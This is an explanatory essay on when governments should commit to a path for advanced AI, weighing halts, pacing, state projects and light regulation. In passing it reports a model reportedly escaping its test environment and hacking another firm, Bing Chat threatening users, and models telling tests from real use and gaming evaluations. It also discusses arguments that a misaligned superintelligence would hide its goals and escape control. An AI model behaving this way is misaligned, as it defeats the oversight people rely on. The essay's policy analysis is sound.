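# Deciding Early or Deliberating Longer: The Dispute over When to Choose a Path for Advanced AI

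## What has to be decided, and why timing is disputed

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Several openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Governments could halt this work, slow it by agreement, bring it under state control, or leave it to competing firms under light rules. Each of these broad courses for AI development is called a path.

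People disagree about which path is best and about when to choose one. The dispute over timing is whether to choose soon and make the choice hard to undo, or to wait for more evidence and wider agreement. People who favor the same path can disagree about timing. For example, two people can agree that a halt will be necessary some day but disagree about whether governments should commit to it now.

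### Four paths and who proposes them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a halt. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer carries out). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though existing models would stay in service. The coalition would also track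 down existing AI chips, forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and outlaw research that advances general AI systems.

The draft sets no end date for the halt, which Scher and colleagues think might last decades. They would lift it once certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

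Paced development, a milder option, means controlling how soon developers build systems above a given capability, without stopping them. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories fear that AI companies are close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They want society to have "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and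 governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise read the request as one to prepare mechanisms and leave the present pace alone. Strictly speaking, then, the signatories want to make a later choice possible and have not chosen a path themselves. Someone could sign in good faith while hoping that nobody ever uses the mechanisms.

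The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had gone much further earlier that month. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), its researchers describe decisive action by the US and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, explained its principles to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would prohibit sudden leaps driven by automated AI research and require developers to publish what they do in their research data centres. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, and it would be reversible. The researchers give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

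A version for one country followed in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list measures that the US government could impose on its own companies, from the crudest to the most refined:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, as a stopgap;
- quotas for computing power, for example at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work that the company must publish;
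- as an alternative to the quotas, a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
- a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, which independent assessors would enforce.

They think the last would be the best regime and also the easiest to run badly, because estimates of risk are subjective.

The case for a state-led project is that companies are the wrong institutions to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a startup cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing a superintelligence, and that no chief executive should have private command of what will at first be the most powerful military weapon. He also argued that competition would push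 laboratories to rush through the most dangerous period, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week. He expected some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily nationalisation. Laboratories and cloud providers might join a venture whose relationship with the Defense Department is roughly like Boeing's.

Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly describing what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. Others have turned his forecast into advice. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across all cognitive work). The forecast has not come true so far, though its deadline has not passed. In *Aschenbrenner's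 Receipts*, Dubach checked it in May 2026 and found that the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars.

The US government is now on the path of lightly regulated competition. The White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The vice president spoke that day of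 working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Even light rules can constrain AI companies. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because of US officials' findings about the model, as Fortune reported.

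The paths overlap. Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved, which would make it much like the halt. Aschenbrenner wants a state project partly so that the United States can build a lead and then give up some of it to work on safety, which is a kind of pacing. A government that picks one path early may therefore keep more freedom than the labels suggest.

### Who is in a position to choose

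A laboratory can choose only for itself, and if it slows down, its rivals will probably use the time to gain ground. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described leading developers who agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary but cannot risk slowing down alone. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing to restrain developers elsewhere, the next-closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

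Lifland and colleagues are less pessimistic about a country acting alone. Chinese companies make progress partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they may also steal algorithms and models, so slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Kokotajlo now also favours regulating domestically first and inviting China afterwards, the reverse of the order in his own scenario.

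Within a country, the executive branch can move fastest. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI needed no new law, and Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could require pacing today with almost no setup time. But a new president can withdraw a predecessor's orders. Legislatures act more slowly, but their statutes last longer. Treaties take longer still, but only a treaty can bind developers on both sides of a border, provided that each side can check on the other. Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and the other governments would verify that it had done so, without a world regulator.

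A decision that is both early and firm is therefore harder to get than it sounds, because most of the bodies that can act early cannot act firmly.

### Deciding, deliberating and drifting

A firm decision is a choice of path that binds those who made it and is hard to reverse. The United States made one in December 1941 when it launched a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. The draft halt treaty would be another if states ratified it, because a state that broke it would face sanctions and possibly measures to disrupt its AI projects.

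Continued deliberation is also a choice, but one about procedure. People who choose it postpone the decision on a path to gather evidence or seek agreement. For example, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* as a shared evidence base. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts and, by design, makes no policy recommendations.

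Indecision means having no chosen path and no agreed procedure or date for choosing one. The US Congress is a fair example. As of late November 2026, it had passed no statute that would settle whether federal law should override state AI laws.

From the outside it can be hard to tell deliberation from indecision, and the parties often disagree about which is happening. The US Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI, which the organisers presented as preparation for legislation. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a process that companies dominated. The history of the atomic bomb has a similar episode. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the US government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. By Aschenbrenner's account, though,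 the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the committee at first ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought the authorities' sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. Nobody had said what finding would oblige the government to act. A workable test for AI is whether the people deliberating can say what will end the deliberation, whether a date, a procedure or a trigger, meaning an observable event, named in advance, that sets off an agreed response.

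An early decision can be a decision to speed up. The Manhattan Project was one, and the White House made another in its action plan, choosing to accelerate AI before anyone could know what the technology would do. Such a decision is easy to overlook because it resembles leaving things alone. But one of the plan's three pillars is building AI infrastructure. A new president could revoke the policy in a day, but the data centres would remain, and Scher and colleagues warn that the further AI hardware spreads, the harder any later agreement will be to verify.

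### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge gave the general problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The effects of a technology are hard to predict until it has been extensively developed and is widely used. By then it is entrenched, and changing it is expensive and slow.

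The two problems form a dilemma because wide use of a technology both reveals its effects and creates dependence on it. A government that waits therefore loses control as it learns. If there is a way out, it is to learn from small trials or keep the technology easy to change, and Collingridge proposed a remedy along these lines.

Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem in AI, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench interventions that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

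The two dilemmas differ in what becomes entrenched. Collingridge worried about the technology, while Bengio and colleagues worry about the rule, since a bad early law can acquire its own officials and defenders and outlast the reasons for it. A government therefore risks lock-in, the state in which something has become very hard to reverse, whether it acts early or late.

Collingridge's assumption that ignorance shrinks with time is also less safe for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Waiting a year might therefore bring more data, but the data might be less trustworthy. Meanwhile, dependence on AI is already growing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week.

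### Three questions that divide the parties

Another year of deliberation is worth having if what people learn in that year is worth more than the control they lose. Almost everyone in this debate would accept that principle, but they disagree about how much each is worth.

People disagree about how evidence of danger will arrive. Aschenbrenner expects it to come late and then all at once. He thinks a frightening demonstration will prompt a rapid response to AI, as happened in the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He called that response "late, crude, blunt", but it came. Kokotajlo thinks one such demonstration has already happened, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. But he does not think it is safe to count on learning from such events, because a capable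 system with the wrong goals might realise that it should hide them, and nobody would then observe the most important failures until too late. Scher and colleagues hold that no reliable method exists to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and conclude that limits have to be in place well before the danger is visible.

The dispute over timing depends partly on how fast the window for action closes, that is, how long a government can still change course without unacceptable losses. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, so inspectors must watch clusters a third as large every year to keep the same assurance. Over five years the reduction is 243-fold, and an inspectorate that could once ignore anything under 10,000 chips would have to find clusters of about 40. The threefold rate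 is a historical average, and a single invention can bring a much larger saving. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which would leave about two years. Lifland and colleagues share much of this worry, but they also think preparation would make pacing more effective and less burdensome, which is a reason to wait a while if the time is actually used to prepare.

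The parties also fear different mistakes that a government could not undo. Scher and colleagues fear extinction because it is irreversible, while they think leaders can always shorten a halt that proves longer than necessary. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up benefits and the American lead, and that a government could abuse the monitoring. Officials who describe a race for dominance fear that a rival will permanently set the world's standards. Aschenbrenner fears theft, because nobody could take back a stolen copy of a superintelligence.

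Kokotajlo and his co-authors try to make the agreement itself reversible. Computing power would keep growing during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much of it and would run faster than before. They propose that each side should be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, either through kill switches that the rival holds or by placing the buildings in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying them would leave both governments roughly where they were when they signed.

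## The case for an early and firm decision

People who want governments to choose a path soon, and to make the choice hard to undo, rely on several independent arguments. A reason to act quickly is not always a reason to act irrevocably, and most of the arguments favour no particular path. Some advocates add that leaving the choice open causes conflict between states or political camps.

### The window closes as the technology grows

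The usual vocabulary for this argument comes from Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied how electricity networks grew. His idea of technological momentum helps to explain the entrenchment that worried Collingridge. As a technology matures, companies, skills, jobs and capital build up around it and make it hard to redirect. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said that "there are few radical shifts and swerves in technology." His example was the large American car, which manufacturers had designed for the cheap energy of the 1930s and which Americans went on driving for decades as petroleum became scarcer.

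Part of the cause lies inside companies. Hughes (1991) recounted in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that the inventor Elmer Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill and money, so he often had to create a new organisation to make and sell a new device.

AI companies have much more to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026). Once pension funds hold those shares, a government that halted frontier development would presumably also reduce voters' savings.

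Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to set up, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. If a treaty takes eight years and the technology might take four, a government that waits to see the technology before starting on the treaty will start too late.

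Hughes thought technology was quite tamable despite its momentum, and his best evidence was British. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties. Early in the twentieth century Chicago had one consolidated and cheap electricity system, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast and another to read by. Politics had plainly steered the technology. But Parliament began when electricity supply was new, so the case fits the claim that early choices last, and it also shows how badly they can turn out.

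Sovacool, Lovell and Ting give a better reply in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, which extends Hughes's account beyond the phase of momentum. They argue that mature systems can be reconfigured or challenged, and can decline, so a missed chance to change course may come again. This is less reassuring for frontier AI than for cars or power grids if people like Kokotajlo are right that companies will automate their own research within a few years.

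Belief in momentum can itself also do harm. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences." Officials who think it is too late to steer AI will probably not try.

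### Waiting also shapes the outcome

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue that a government that postpones its choice does not leave matters as they were. "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision," they wrote in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). They compare waiting for uncertainty to clear with letting pollution run its course before starting to clean it up.

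This matters mainly for the burden of proof. People who ask for delay usually expect advocates of a rule to justify it but see no need to justify having no rule. If inaction is also a policy, its supporters should also have to estimate the harm it will do. That doesn't show that acting now is better, because a bad rule can also do harm. A firm early decision about steam trains, for example, would have dealt with the wrong danger. By Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's account, the authorities at first worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded.

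Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also give the best reply. They call the choice between a wrong rule now and lost control later a fallacy, because it assumes that a government has only one chance to regulate AI. Legislators can change a rule when they know more, and the two writers want regulators to make learning and revision part of their normal work. They admit that this is difficult. Agreement on a rule is often hard to reach, and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence counts against them. In practice, a government may get only a few attempts, years apart.

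### A high standard of proof favours inaction

Many opponents of early rules say they would accept rules if the evidence were good enough. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

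Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that the process which produces evidence about AI is skewed, so a high bar will keep missing certain kinds of risk. They identify these biases:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on what had caused it.
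- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model to stop making openly harmful statements about a group while its subtler associations remain. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.
- Unprecedented harms leave no record in advance. Nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.
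- AI researchers are a narrow group, mostly male and English-speaking, and they may overlook harms to people unlike themselves, such as those that follow caste or language in India.
- The field prizes performance. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that their authors stressed technical performance far more than user rights or ethical principles.
- Industry is entangled with research. Most computer science academics in one survey had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Five of the seventeen people behind the call for a high evidentiary standard had company ties that their article did not disclose.

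Casper and colleagues cite a precedent for this from the debate over tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

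Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which restrict what a company may make or do, from process rules, which require it to record and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

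Under the proposal's fifteen objectives, governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would have to register their frontier systems, assess the risks, admit independent assessors, and document their computing power, security and shutdown procedures. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. Without a duty to document, some of this evidence would never exist, because lawyers commonly advise companies against writing dangers down in case an opposing attorney uses an engineer's worried email to win a lawsuit.

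This argument for an early decision is narrow, because a government could meet all fifteen objectives and still not have chosen a path. The objectives may also be the easiest part of the dispute to settle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the disclosure of serious incidents. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supported all of these in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), although he wants a pause that Amodei rejects.

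The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because Casper and colleagues chose tobacco and climate change with hindsight, knowing that the alarm had proved right. Nobody has compiled with the same care a list of false alarms, such as the fear that railway passengers would suffocate. Skewed evidence also does not show which way the truth lies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, hold that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Better reporting would help with dangers that appear gradually in deployed systems, but much less with the unprecedented dangers that worry advocates of a halt.

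### Only a firm commitment changes behaviour

The arguments so far support acting soon. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott supplied an argument for acting firmly. Before their work, economists had trouble explaining why a government should ever bind itself. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that it seemed an official with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have prescribed, and that discretion was therefore at least as good as any rule.

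This reasoning leaves out the fact that people act now on what they expect officials to do later, as Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government would rather have no houses in a flood plain, but would build expensive levees if houses were there. Builders know this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. Rational people would have lived elsewhere if they had been sure the government would not build levees.

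A laboratory that expects its regulator to relent is in the same position as the builders. Suppose a regulator announces that it will license a model only if the developer did thorough safety work, which can be done only during training. To use invented figures, the work costs 10, a safe model is worth 100 to society, and a model trained without the work is worth 70 because of the harm it will probably do. The laboratory skips the work and presents a finished model. The regulator must now choose between a model worth 70 and no model, and if it cares only about the public, it will grant the licence. The laboratory skipped the work because it foresaw this. If the regulator had been unable to relent, the laboratory would have done the work, and society would have gained 90 instead of 70.

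Kydland and Prescott express the difference in a model with two periods. Let $S$ be social welfare, $\pi_2$ the government's decision in the second period, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ what private parties do in each period. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how private parties respond to policy. An official who decides in the second period, taking the past as given, picks the $\pi_2$ for which

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

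The best plan made in advance has to satisfy a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The extra term measures how the expected decision changes earlier behaviour, and how much that behaviour matters to society. By the second period the laboratory has already trained its model, so the official ignores the term. The term is zero only if laboratories ignore what regulators will do, or if their earlier conduct affects no one else.

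The bad result does not require a corrupt or short-sighted official. It follows even when, as Kydland and Prescott assume, there is an agreed social goal and the policymaker understands the effects of each action. The threat to refuse a licence lacks time consistency, meaning that the official who made it no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* names prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, as a field where the problem is especially notable.

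Current promises to slow AI are largely discretionary. Anthropic says that, "as an experiment", it will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training (Amodei, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that Amodei presents such measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments. He also says that self-regulation is not enough and that the law should compel compliance, as it does in aviation and medicine. A rival that expects the experiment to end once it becomes burdensome has little reason to slow down in response.

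Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes an October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause", which would physically remove the choice to train frontier models. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train these models and allow only chips that run approved ones. Producers would phase out the older chips. This is conceivable because one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines and depends on a single German firm for their mirrors. The article suggests such a pause could last a decade or more. A government that changed its mind would have to restart production of training chips before it could rejoin the race, and other countries could probably see it doing so.

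The best objection to Kydland and Prescott's argument also concerns their assumptions, which leave out uncertainty. A regulator of AI knows neither how large the danger is nor whether a given kind of safety work reduces it. If the work in the example turned out to be useless, a regulator who could not relent would still make every laboratory pay 10 for it. One answer is to make the commitment conditional. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out in advance different responses to different circumstances, so a government can bind itself without choosing a single course. But people then have to foresee those circumstances and agree on how to recognise them. This makes a conditional rule harder to write than an unconditional one, though less likely to be wrong.

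### Errors that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drafted the halt treaty. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity will not get to learn from its mistakes with superintelligence. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well by some measure, rather than writing its goals into it, and do not know what it has come to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with goals its developers did not intend. They also think it would have a motive to take resources people need and could win any struggle over them.

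Engineers usually cope with this kind of ignorance by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. That can work while AI systems are too weak to escape human control. But the methods must also work on the first system that is strong enough, which will differ in the most important way from everything the engineers tested, because it will actually be able to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair after launch. Since nobody can tell in advance which system will be the first, they want an international ban before anyone gets close.

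Bengio makes the argument more tentatively. He points out that legislatures keep patching their laws as corporate lawyers find loopholes, and that a superintelligence would be better at finding them than the best legal team. "It is not clear that we will be able to iterate many times", he writes. This challenges Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's reply that rules can be revised. They are right about statutes, but rules can be revised only if someone is still able to do so after the first mistake.

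Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, uses the analogy of a motorist in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not make the drive safe, so the motorist should stop. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar practical conclusion on 1 December 2026. Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, he wrote, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down. Lifland does not believe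 anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Lifland also estimated that the milder measures would achieve little. His group's model suggests that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model for AI research, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's decision to put off the main training of its next model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks his group's model somewhat underestimates this effect. These figures are medians from very uncertain distributions and come from people who favour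 a pause.

This position is early but not especially firm, since it names the conditions under which the pause would end. A much firmer bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei gives the fullest reply. In September he had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, the chance of disaster varies with how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, that AI will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building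 AI safely was impossible.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. The two disagree about whether that success carries over to much stronger systems. Each generation's failures may resemble the next one's closely enough to be instructive if capabilities grow gradually, but they may not if there is a sharp break at the point where a system could defeat its overseers. Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at telling a test from real use, which counts somewhat in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares.

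Amodei's point about feasibility is harder to dismiss. In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026), Semafor's technology columnist called the AI Futures Project's earlier plan "pie-in-the-sky". An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Lifland's proposal at least includes a fallback, but if Scher and colleagues are right that China would catch up about six months after the US stopped alone, negotiators would have little time to reach a deal.

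### The mirror case for committing early to speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the White House also want early commitments, and much of their reasoning has the same form. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will decide the military balance. A lead of one to three years could give a country an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He therefore wants the United States to secure its laboratories at once, because good security takes years to build, and to host the largest data centres itself instead of leaving them to dictatorships that offer cheap power. He also argues that the lead must be long enough to leave time for safety work, and that two months would be too short.

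The White House is concerned more with markets and standards than with superintelligence. Its July 2025 action plan calls for building infrastructure at home and exporting American chips and models to allies before they turn to a rival. The exports are meant to create technological momentum, since a country that has trained its engineers on American systems and built its services on them will find switching expensive.

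Kydland and Prescott's logic also applies to promises of light regulation. A company that spends billions on a data centre has to believe that a later government will not forbid its use. A firm promise may therefore attract investment that a revocable one would not, which gives advocates of speed a reason to prefer a statute to an executive order.

Both camps think that AI may soon become powerful enough to determine who holds power, and that the early moves will shape everything after them. Neither regards waiting as neutral or expects competing companies to restrain themselves for long. Both fear an irreversible mistake, but they disagree about which one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the mistake would be to build a superintelligence with present methods, and that it hardly matters who does it. Aschenbrenner is more worried about letting the Chinese government build one first. He takes misalignment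 seriously but considers it an engineering problem that can be solved, given enough of a lead.

The best reply to the case for speed is to dispute that condition. If alignment needs many years of slower work, as Lifland believes, a lead of six months or even two years will not provide enough time. Some of what American companies gain by hurrying also goes to the Chinese companies that train on the American models' outputs. Advocates of speed can answer that the alternative requires Beijing to accept limits and keep to them, and there is so far little evidence that it would. Homeland Security Newswire reported that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. An American pause of the kind Lifland proposes would test whether China is willing to slow down, but the United States would give up part of its lead.

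## The case for continued deliberation

Two groups of writers want more deliberation about AI, but they want to postpone different decisions. One group, mostly lawyers, economists and computer scientists, would postpone regulation, or at least its more ambitious forms, until governments know more about how AI causes harm. The other, mainly philosophers, would postpone choosing humanity's long-term future until people have had a very long time to think about what is valuable. The two groups are not natural allies, because stopping companies and states from deciding the long-term future before then requires the kind of early restriction that opponents of hasty regulation distrust.

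### Why legislators might wait

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) claim that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Like Bengio and colleagues, they fear that bad rules will become locked in, since companies reorganise around even a badly designed statute.

Their main example from AI is the compute threshold. The sponsors of SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York treated the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for its danger, so that the stricter duties would apply only to the biggest models. But developers use more computing power every year, so more models cross the threshold, and a rule meant for exceptional cases ends up applying to everybody. A large market's mistakes can also spread beyond its borders, as happened when a California flammability rule for furniture in effect became a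 national standard.

Dickinson and Frazier also doubt that governments can enforce the laws they pass. If a law requires audits but the agency has nobody who can evaluate the results, companies produce paperwork and nobody learns much from it. They compare such audits to the environmental impact statements that American law requires for many projects. The average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the Government Accountability Office found little information on whether the process is worth it.

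If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want each law to have an expiry date (a sunset clause), a delayed start until an agency can enforce it (a sunrise clause), and a required later review of whether it worked. They do not expect American politicians to do this, since voters reward visible action. So they would rely mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot invents a damaging falsehood about someone, that person can sue for defamation. If an autonomous system injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have foreseen when drafting a statute.

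Dickinson and Frazier support their claim about haste with examples but do not count the cases for and against it. Their argument about gridlock also applies to waiting. If Congress is too gridlocked to repair a bad statute, it may also be too gridlocked to pass a good one when the evidence arrives, which would make waiting about as hard to reverse as acting. Courts can compensate people only after an injury, and only if they can find a defendant able to pay. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new systemic risks may need targeted, temporary statutes on top of the common law, but they do not explain how legislators would recognise such a risk in time.

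An economic version of the argument comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares a regulator to a company that holds a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to make an investment. Deferring the decision has a value of its own if the future is uncertain and more information is coming. A regulator who adopts a rule today gives up this option value, so on this reasoning a rule that does slightly more good than harm is not yet worth adopting.

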